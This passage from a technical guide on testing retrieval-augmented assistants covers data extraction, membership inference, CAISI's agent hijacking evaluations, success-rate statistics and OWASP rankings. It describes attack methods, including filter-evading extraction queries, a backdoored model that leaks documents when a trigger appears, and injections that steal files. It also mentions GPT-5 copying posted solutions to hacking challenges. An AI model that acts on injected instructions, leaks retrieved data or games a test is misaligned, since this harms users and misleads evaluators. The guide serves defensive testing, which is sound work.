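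The owner needs to decide whether employees who lose access to a document may keep its text in old conversations, much as they might keep a printout. Letting the assistant carry that text into a new conversation is harder to justify. The tester should check for both.

A search can show only that the assistant no longer retrieves deleted text. The vector may still be on disk, as the Chroma experiments on stored embeddings showed. Deleted text can also return from backups. If the firm restores last month's backup, it brings back files that people have since deleted and the looser permissions that they have since tightened. The tester can restore an old backup to the test system and repeat the searches before any connector runs, to see whether users can reach the old chunks.

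### Documents the system may use but not reproduce

Even a perfect permission filter can let confidential details reach a user. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked about the common side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details from a patient's confidential record in its answer. If the hospital built the assistant to draw on past cases, the filter was right to admit the record. A filter can only admit a chunk to the prompt or keep it out. It can't let the model use the chunk and also stop it from repeating the contents. Once the record is in the prompt, only the model's behaviour and any check on its output can keep those details out of the answer. Licensed handbooks and old customer complaints raise the same problem.

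Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, measured how much text an attacker could extract in this way with questions alone. One part of each query steered the search towards certain documents, and another made the model reproduce what it had retrieved. The corpora were 500,000 Enron emails and 200,000 doctor-patient conversations, and the system retrieved two documents per query. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the emails, 250 untargeted queries retrieved 452 different emails, and 116 of the answers copied at least 20 tokens directly. Another 250 queries, about specific diseases, extracted 148 of the targeted medical conversations.

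The models in that experiment are long out of date, but newer ones still have the same problem. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks on 14 models, with 200 queries per attack. The table shows three of the attacks on Enron emails. PoR explores the corpus by keyword, RAG-Thief builds each query from text that has already leaked, and IKEA uses questions that look ordinary.

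| Model | Attack | Retrieval coverage | Queries that caused a leak | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | PoR | 88.4% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Gemini-3-flash | RAG-Thief | 69.4% | 61.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini-3-flash | IKEA | 48.2% | 48.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | PoR | 85.7% | 99.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | RAG-Thief | 57.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | IKEA | 58.9% | 27.0% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PoR | 75.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |
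| DeepSeek-V3 | RAG-Thief | 74.8% | 97.3% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | IKEA | 48.8% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Coverage and total leakage are percentages of the largest number of different chunks that 200 queries could return, not of the whole corpus. If the system retrieves five chunks per query, that maximum is 1,000, so a score of 88% means about 880 different chunks.

Total leakage is close to the product of the table's other two columns. For PoR on GPT-5.1, 0.857 × 0.990 gives 85%, and the measured figure is 83%. The tester can therefore diagnose an extraction result the same way as a poisoning result, by separating what the search returned from what the model did with it. A single attack isn't enough, because RAG-Thief alone makes GPT-5.1 look fairly safe and DeepSeek-V3 very leaky, while PoR alone suggests the opposite.

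Zhang and colleagues also found that models tend to leak more when they follow instructions better (a correlation of 0.58) and when their systems' answers keep more closely to the retrieved text. These are only correlations, but the second is easy to explain, because an owner who wants answers faithful to the sources is asking for something close to quotation. Upgrading the model to improve the answers could increase extraction, so the tester should repeat the test after each upgrade.

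Filters help against crude attacks. On a financial corpus with DeepSeek-V3, a second model that screened each incoming question cut leakage from five of the six attacks to below 1%. When the researchers disguised the extraction request as a harmless task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6% despite the screening. Adding a check that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text reduced the highest figure to 30%. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, summarising the chunks before they reached the model cut untargeted extraction by about half. It worked poorly when the attacker wanted something specific, and the number of personal details extracted from the Enron emails rose, because a summary written for a question keeps the details relevant to that question.

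Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced IKEA in *Silent Leaks* and designed it to avoid filters that look for suspicious requests. The attacker starts with keywords related to the corpus and asks natural questions about them. According to *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the program then moves towards subjects that produced useful answers and away from those that didn't. The scores in the table probably understate what such an attacker learns, because LeakDojo counts copied wording, and a competitor could learn the contents of a handbook from accurate paraphrases. However, LeakDojo's screening model also cut IKEA's leakage on the financial corpus from 13.6% to 0.3%, which is surprising for an attack built from harmless questions. LeakDojo treats each attack as a question plus a fixed instruction to the model, and the screening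 may have caught the instruction rather than the question.

*ALDEN* (2026) reports an attack that extracts documents better than earlier methods by estimating how the corpus's subjects are distributed, though only against systems with no defences. *RAGLeak* (2026) assumes that the owner has installed a language model that an attacker tampered with before release. The model behaves normally until a query contains a secret trigger, then outputs the retrieved documents in encoded form. Checking for copied wording does little to catch encoded text, so the owner has to know where the model came from.

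The most dependable defence is to remove, before ingestion, any details that no answer needs. Chibueze and Goriola had software scan and classify the manufacturer's documents, then either redacted the sensitive ones or sent them to a person for review. If the firm wants its assistant to learn from old complaints, it can keep the problem and the solution and delete the customer's name. To test what remains, the tester plants complaints that each contain a useful solution and a marker that should never appear in an answer. The tester then asks ordinary questions to check that the assistant still gives the solutions, and runs 200 queries from each of several attacks to count the markers it reveals.

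### Finding out whether a document is in the corpus

In membership inference, an attacker who has a document, or knows a good deal about it, tries to find out whether the corpus contains it. The answer can be sensitive even if no text leaks. For example, a person's record in a cancer clinic's corpus suggests that the person has cancer. A publisher might also want to know whether a company has copied its handbook.

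*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes an early method for testing whether a text is in the index: include the text in a query and ask the system whether it appears in the context. Such queries are easy to detect. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify queries as natural or suspicious, and it caught every query of this type.

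Their own method uses a language model to write 30 ordinary questions that someone could answer only with the target document. The attacker puts the questions to the system and scores the answers. If the document is in the corpus, the search should find it and most answers should be right. The attacker uses similar documents known to be absent to set the score above which the target counts as present. Testing one document costs less than $0.02, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the embedding model or the language model. The method fails when the model can answer without the document, from its training or from another text on the same subject.

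GPT-4o flagged only 1.2% of these questions. A commercial filter, Lakera Guard, flagged 5% of them but 12.6% of ordinary medical questions, so blocking the questions it flags would inconvenience patients more than attackers. Monitoring a whole session works somewhat better. If the flags are independent, GPT-4o would flag at least one of the 30 questions in about 30% of attacks, compared with 6% of sessions of 30 ordinary questions, of which it flags 0.2%. An operator could treat a flag as a reason to look more closely at the session, but not as proof of an attack.

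Naseh and colleagues report that their method found about twice as many of the documents present as earlier attacks did, with the threshold set to wrongly identify 1% of absent documents as present. Even a 1% error rate matters if most of the attacker's candidates are absent. If an attacker tests 1,000 patient records and ten are in the corpus, the attack will wrongly identify about ten others as present, so even if it finds all ten real ones, about half of its positive results will be wrong.

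A filter that runs before the search should prevent membership inference on documents the user isn't allowed to read, as long as refusals don't reveal that those documents exist. In the Office365ITPros test, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the invented project but couldn't disclose the contents. This was harmless because the user had written the email, but the same reply to anyone else would have confirmed that the project existed.

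The firm's tester can check for this with a blind test. A colleague writes 200 short finance documents about invented subjects, tosses a coin for each, and ingests only the ones that get heads. The tester, who doesn't know which were ingested, uses a sales account to question the assistant about all 200 and guesses whether each is present. Guessing at random would get between 86 and 114 right about 95% of the time. If the tester gets 130 right, the assistant is leaking information about finance's files to the sales account, even if no finance chunk appears in the results. The tester then compares refusals, the number of results and response times for present and absent documents to find the source of the leak.

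## Measuring attacks on a system whose answers vary: the US government's agent hijacking tests

The tests of the firm's assistant produce counts, such as seven false answers to 100 questions or no tool calls in 1,200 runs. A model's answers vary, so the same test could give a different count the next day, and a better attack could give a much higher one. The US government's AI safety institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured both effects in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. New attacks on one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, and repeated attempts at another set of attacks raised their success rate from 57% to 80%.

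CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. For example, if the firm's assistant could send email, a supplier's invoice might contain instructions for the assistant to forward finance documents.

### The AgentDojo test environment

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe four simulated environments filled with invented data, and tools that let an agent read or change that data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as emailing the user's security code to a stranger. The framework pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

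| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Online bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

That makes 629 test cases, and the framework has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

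For each case, the software puts the attack text into an email, file or web page that the agent will need for the user's task. It then gives the agent the request and lets it call tools until it finishes. Afterwards a short program checks the environment for signs that the attack worked, such as an email containing the code sent to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

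The agent is almost certain to read the attack, so the result corresponds to the generation half of the poisoning formula. Testers of a retrieval system also have to measure how often a search returns the planted text.

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate, along with how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack and how many it completes correctly during one. The last two measure usefulness, which matters because weak agents can look safe. In the original experiments, more capable models were easier to hijack, probably because less capable ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. The framework can therefore give the agent each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack doesn't show that it resisted.

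Small changes in wording could greatly change an attack's success rate. An attack that called GPT-4o "the model" and its owner "the user" succeeded 45.8% of the time. Using the correct names for both raised this to 47.7%, but using the wrong name for the owner cut it to 23.2%. A tester who copies a published attack and forgets to change the name could accidentally halve the measured rate.

### New attacks and more attempts

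CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in October 2024 and was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The staff first fixed bugs in the existing scenarios. They also added more harmful injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out these tasks too.

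CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and measured them on the rest, so the result couldn't come from tuning an attack to the tasks in the final test. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the evaluators hadn't designed them for those. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who adapt to a defence have broken defences with a reported attack success rate of zero on fixed tests.

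CAISI tested the effect of repeated attempts with five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because the average doesn't show the differences in success and harm that matter most to an owner. The agent often ran a malicious script that could give an attacker control of the computer. File theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email.

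### Later official and commercial figures

Those rates describe a model that is now two years old. In September 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. An owner can't work out from this ratio how often either group failed. When CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, it measured capabilities but not hijacking.

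CAISI also helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and reported by Dziemian and colleagues. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful act and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's co-authors include employees of several companies whose models were tested, but participants saw the models only under random names.

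CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because they recreate some of the pressure from real attackers, who keep looking for new methods. Participants in the paper's competition had an advantage over most real attackers, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they couldn't continue an attack over several turns.

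Developers now publish their own figures. The table gives some from 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Tested by or for | Conditions | Attempts allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
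| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Coding, adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
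| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | The same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI's own indirect injection tests | Average over attempts | 3.77% |

Both companies benefit from low numbers for their own models. The table also can't show whether Opus 4.8 was weaker at coding than Opus 4.6 or faced stronger attacks.

### What a count of zero means

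Suppose a tester runs an attack 50 times and it never succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same chance of success p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The tester finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The 95% upper bound is therefore 5.8%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. When a large number of runs, n, produces no successes, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

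The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations an owner cares about, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. An attacker using a method the test didn't include could succeed more often.

The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. The firm's tester saw no payment change or tool call in 1,200 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.25% if each run counts as a trial. But those runs used only 20 emails, 60 times each. The tester therefore has a sample of only 20 for estimating how often a new email of the same kind would work at least once in 60 runs, and the upper bound on that rate is 14%. The tester would have learned more by writing more emails than by repeating the same ones.

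When the count is above zero, the tester reports a confidence interval, which gives a lower bound as well. If a test were repeated many times, at least 95% of its 95% intervals would include the true rate. In the poisoning test, seven of 100 answers gave the false hotel limit while the planted page was present (exact 95% interval 2.9% to 13.9%), and two of 100 did so after its deletion (0.2% to 7.0%). If the page had no effect, two separate samples of 100 would differ by at least this much in about one comparison in six. Since the tester asked the same questions both times, comparing the answers question by question could give a clearer result.

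### When repeated attempts are not independent

The earlier formula for repeated test runs also applies to an attacker's attempts. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker who can send the firm a hundred emails would therefore probably succeed, even though a report might describe the assistant as 98% resistant.

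The formula holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 2% could also mean that the attack always works in two situations out of 100 and never works in the others. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker would then have succeeded in 2% of the situations, not 87%. Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent and had equal chances, the rate would rise from 4.7% to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. CAISI's 57% would have risen to almost 100% after 25 attempts, but the measured average was 80%. The agent was evidently much harder to hijack in some cases than in others.

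Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who reads each answer and rewrites the attack should improve, so success may rise faster than the formula predicts. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models began to accumulate faster after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found a method that worked and reused it. If a cache returns a stored answer, repeating an attack a hundred times tests it only once. Repetition also adds little when the tester turns off the randomness in the model's choice of words, as in the AgentDojo study of 13 models described in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). This setting makes results easier to reproduce but leaves out much of the variation that users would see.

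Dependence between attacks makes confidence intervals too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. Tens of thousands of independent trials would give an interval that narrow, but a few skilled participants contributed a large share of the attacks. Another competition with different participants could easily produce a rate outside the interval. Testers can account for this by resampling by participant or by attack template, rather than by individual attack, when they calculate the interval.

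### Errors by the judge

AgentDojo can check by program whether an email left the system. Other outcomes, such as whether an answer misled the user, need a person or another language model to judge them. Suppose an attack truly succeeds 2% of the time, and an automated judge recognises 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures. The observed rate is:

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

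The judge's measured attack success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three-quarters of the attacks it marks as successful had failed. The measured rate would be 5% even if every attack failed.

If the tester knows both error rates, they can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.05 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.85, the difference between 0.90 and 0.05. This gives 2% again. But when successes are rare, a small error in an assumed rate can greatly change the result. If the judge actually flags 6% of failures and the tester assumes 5%, the corrected rate is 3.2% instead of 2%.

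To measure the judge's errors, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include attacks the judge marked as failures, or it won't show how many successes the judge missed. If 2% of attacks actually succeed, a random sample of 500 transcripts would contain only about ten successes, so the tester may need to add known ones.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In its example, attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers. Yet the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second. The paper cites a real case in which judges often mistook a safe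 type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. A defence that makes the assistant describe the attack it has just refused could cause the same problem, so the tester should measure the judge's errors separately with and without the defence.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

A success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates support a claim about which system is safer only if comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense and each test measures its own probability accurately. Their examples come from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, but the argument applies to hijacking too.

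In one published comparison, a new jailbreaking method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers drew 392 answers to each request for the new method and let a scoring model choose the one most likely to count as a success, but they drew only one answer for the older method. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent draws 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. With the randomness set high, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

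Results for a single model can differ widely, as they do for Claude Opus 4.5. The figures below come from Dziemian and colleagues, The Decoder, and an Anthropic test in which the attacker adapts to the model and gets 100 attempts in each browser environment.

| What the evaluators counted for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the competition, out of about 12,000 | 0.5% |
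| Competition scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% |
| Successes among 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Single attempts in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts on that benchmark | 63% |
| Attacks by Anthropic's adaptive browser attacker, model alone | 8.0% |
| The same attacker, with Anthropic's improved safeguards | 1.4% |

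These figures are consistent with each other. The 2.5% is higher than the 0.5%, for example, because the researchers reran only attacks that had succeeded before. A buyer comparing one company's 1.4% with another's 63% might mistake a difference in counting for a large difference in security.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In the competition, participants could try an attack any number of times and submit only the attempts they wanted judged. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The researchers used all attempts, so an attack that worked but was never submitted counted as a failure.

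The average success rate also depends on the attacker's goals and the users' tasks. In the original AgentDojo experiments with GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, but attacks never succeeded at one travel task that required two unrelated harmful actions. A test with more tasks like the Slack ones would make the same agent look worse. Some goals may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests one jailbreaking study treated as harmful included a question about how to use dating apps successfully.

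OpenAI reports 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic reports 20.0%, but the two tests used different attacks, environments and numbers of attempts. Adjusting for the number of attempts doesn't reconcile the figures, since 15 independent attempts at 3.77% would give a 44% chance of at least one success. The 20.0% can reasonably be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Anthropic reports both from the same benchmark with 15 attempts, though the two models may have run with different settings and safeguards.

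### The minimum record for repeating a test

OWASP's advice to report how often an attack on an agent succeeded is useful only if another team can tell what the number measures. A report should record at least:

- The exact model version, date, standing instructions, tools, randomness and reasoning settings, and active safeguards. For a retrieval system, it also needs a saved copy of the corpus and the search settings.
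- The attacker's goal, access and knowledge, including whether they could see earlier answers and change the attack.
- Every user task and attack text, how the testers chose them, and whether they developed the attacks on the same tasks that they used for the final measurement.
- The number of attempts on each case, the rule for stopping, and whether the rate refers to single attempts or to at least one success in several.
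- The definition of success, with the program or the judge's model, instructions and threshold, and the judge's error rates for each system.
- The successes and attempts for each task, with confidence intervals, along with any runs that the testers left out and why.
- The full transcripts, with every tool call.

CAISI (2026) reports some details of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, including the agent software, the model settings and the limits on how much text the model could process. The evaluators first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in their own set-up. For hijacking tests, NIST has published its extended version of AgentDojo, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so another team can run the same scenarios.

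Publishing every attack text would help attackers, so Dziemian and colleagues released the competition's software without the attacks, gave the full data to the US and UK institutes, and published only 95 attacks that had failed on every closed model. A commissioned tester can similarly give the attack texts to the system's owner and leave them out of the version of the report meant for wider circulation.

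Later readers can use the transcripts to check what happened in a run counted as a success. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from a set of hacking challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had taken the answer from a solution posted online instead of solving the challenge as intended.

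## What standards, laws and incident records ask of a test

Many owners consult a published list of risks, a standard or a law to decide which tests to commission. The best-known list is the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. OWASP (2026) published its third edition on 3 August. Respan, which sells red-teaming software, notes that the list has no legal force but that auditors and large customers treat it as a baseline.

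OWASP added vector and embedding weaknesses to the list in the 2025 edition, in eighth place. In 2026 they rank ninth:

| Category | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (the model can do more than its task needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain (flawed or altered models, data or software from others) | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
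| Unbounded consumption (requests that exhaust the service or the budget) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (false output that a person or program relies on) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (unchecked output reaches another program) | 5 | 10 |

Unbounded consumption and misinformation moved above vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling moved below them. Changes in those three categories alone could therefore explain why vector and embedding weaknesses fell one place.

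### A ranking from votes and incidents

In earlier editions of the OWASP list, practitioners' votes alone decided the ranking. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Classifiers sorted 6,639 of them (86%) into categories, and the rest had too little detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for only one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year to overturn the practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time there had been enough data to influence the decision.

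The voters' ranking and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's statement that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation had the widest gap on the list: voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record.

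The weights don't fully explain the order. Suppose OWASP had averaged each category's two ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so its average would be at least:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it first overall, so OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as each category's share of the votes and incidents, or made an exception. With shares, a large enough lead in the vote could keep prompt injection first despite few incidents. Checking the ranking requires the underlying scores as well as the weights.

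### Why so few injections are on record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. Citadelo, a penetration-testing firm, goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), writing that exploitation in production is becoming rarer. The incident count can't show such a trend because OWASP's earlier editions had no incident data for comparison.

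Another explanation is that the databases miss most injections. A simple model separates the two:

recorded cases = a × s × d × p × c

Here, a is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, d is the share of successes that someone discovers, p is the share of discoveries that someone publishes, and c is the share of published cases that the classifiers label as prompt injection.

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts and 1% succeed. If people discover half of the successes and publish a fifth of those, and the classifiers label them all correctly, the database shows 100 cases. If ten times as many attempts succeed (10%), but people discover only a tenth of the successes and publish a fifth of those, and the classifiers label half of the published cases correctly, the database still shows 100.

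OWASP's explanation is about how often attacks succeed, and some evidence supports it. All the models in the Gray Swan competition resisted most single attempts, though success rates were much higher in tests that allowed repeated attempts. OWASP itself advises designing systems on the assumption that the model will eventually be fooled, which would be strange advice if defences had nearly eliminated successful attacks.

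The other three factors are also likely to be low. If a hidden sentence makes an assistant give a false account number for a supplier, there is no error message and the answer looks normal, so the firm may never discover the cause. If it does, it has little reason to publish. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many organisations use, and nobody else has to fix a flaw in one firm's own assistant.

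Classification can hide more cases. EchoLeak fits the first, second and tenth categories of the 2026 list. According to Invicti, the tenth now covers software that automatically fetches resources named in a model's output. If each record gets only one label, two of these categories lose a case. Excessive agency covers harmful actions regardless of why the model misbehaved, so a hijacked agent that deletes files may be counted there. A false answer looks like ordinary misinformation if nobody finds the document that caused it.

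The word "incident" here also covers both flaws that someone could exploit, which vulnerability databases record, and damage that has happened, which harm databases record. Microsoft found no customers affected by EchoLeak, so that record describes a flaw with no known victim. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused real harm, but his description of the incidents overstates what records like EchoLeak's show.

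Researchers could estimate how many cases the public databases miss by comparing them with an independent list. Suppose firms that investigate breaches know of 60 successful injections, the databases hold 40, and 8 cases are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 8 = 300, so the databases hold about 13% of the cases. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, but famous cases tend to be on both, which would make the estimate too low. If the databases held nearly every known case, OWASP's explanation would look much stronger.

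Until someone makes such a comparison, it seems safer to assume that the record is incomplete, with defences as a partial cause. In the retrieval layer, an altered vector or a chunk that reaches the wrong tenant can go unnoticed as easily as an injection, so a low incident count for vector and embedding weaknesses would be weak evidence of how common they are.

### What the vector category contains

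OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists five risks: unauthorised access, leaks between users who share a store, embedding inversion, data poisoning, and changes in the model's behaviour. The last can occur without an attacker. In OWASP's example, an assistant with retrieval gives a student accurate advice about loan repayments but loses the sympathetic tone it had without retrieval. A security tester would normally leave this kind of problem to whoever evaluates answer quality.

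The OWASP entry recommends permission-aware stores, validation of sources, review of combined datasets, and logs that nobody can alter. It includes no test procedure, number of queries to run, or threshold for how much reconstructed text is too much. Its advice to accept data only from trusted and verified sources is hard to apply to the firm's invoice mailbox, which exists to receive email from outsiders. The extraction tool it recommends for detecting hidden text would catch white text on a white background but not a false hotel limit in ordinary black type.

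Invicti describes the scope of the 2026 entry as unchanged, while Respan describes a wider scope that includes agents' memories, caches that match questions by similarity, and software that uses embeddings to find duplicates, because in each case a similarity search can decide what the model sees. Respan also distinguishes the category from prompt injection because these attacks exploit the geometry of the vectors and the search, and many work without any instruction in the retrieved text. That description fits the signed vectors that didn't match their text, but not the first scenario in the 2025 entry, an ordinary indirect prompt injection in which a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate.

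SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, adds that an attacker may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when logins work correctly. A tester would therefore need to run a membership test, such as the coin-toss experiment with the firm's finance documents, as well as search for forbidden chunks.

Many flaws in a retrieval system belong to other categories, or to several. This is one way to assign those from earlier sections:

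| Flaw | Possible categories in the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| The EchoLeak email | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling |
| SQL injection in Lilli's web interface | None directly, since OWASP covers it in a separate list for web applications |
| System prompts readable in Lilli's database | Hidden context exposure |
| A false hotel limit in the wiki | Data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses |
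| A shipped vector that doesn't match its text | Supply chain, vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Text reconstructed from a stolen index | Sensitive information disclosure, vector and embedding weaknesses |
| A finance chunk returned to a sales clerk | Sensitive information disclosure, vector and embedding weaknesses |

The ninth-place ranking is therefore a poor guide to how much of a test should cover retrieval. An owner who allocated time by rank might test the index last, even though a permission fault there would be an instance of the second-ranked risk.

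The OWASP list works better as a check on a test's scope. Respan suggests naming the feature that makes each category reachable, such as the retrieval pipeline or a tool, and separating tests that need only a conversation from those that need access to the ingestion path. It also recommends recording the list's edition with each finding, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption. For assistants that can call tools or carry memory between sessions, OWASP refers readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025.

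### Binding rules, voluntary standards and drafts

The firm probably has a legal duty to test its assistant, even without any AI-specific law. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the protection works. The firm's invoices and emails contain people's names and payment details, so the GDPR covers them if the firm's processing falls under EU law. The regulation sets no method for testing a vector store, but the owner would struggle to defend never having tested the permission filter.

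The EU AI Act imposes more specific duties on high-risk systems. Its list of these includes software that filters job applications, so the CV system in OWASP's scenario would normally count as high-risk, but an assistant that quotes a travel policy probably would not. Article 9 requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability.

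Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists several attacks, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention retrieval, embeddings or vector stores. A CV planted in a retrieval store isn't part of the model's training data, so the article's term "data poisoning" doesn't clearly cover it, though the broader duty to resist manipulation does. The Act also leaves providers to set the thresholds.

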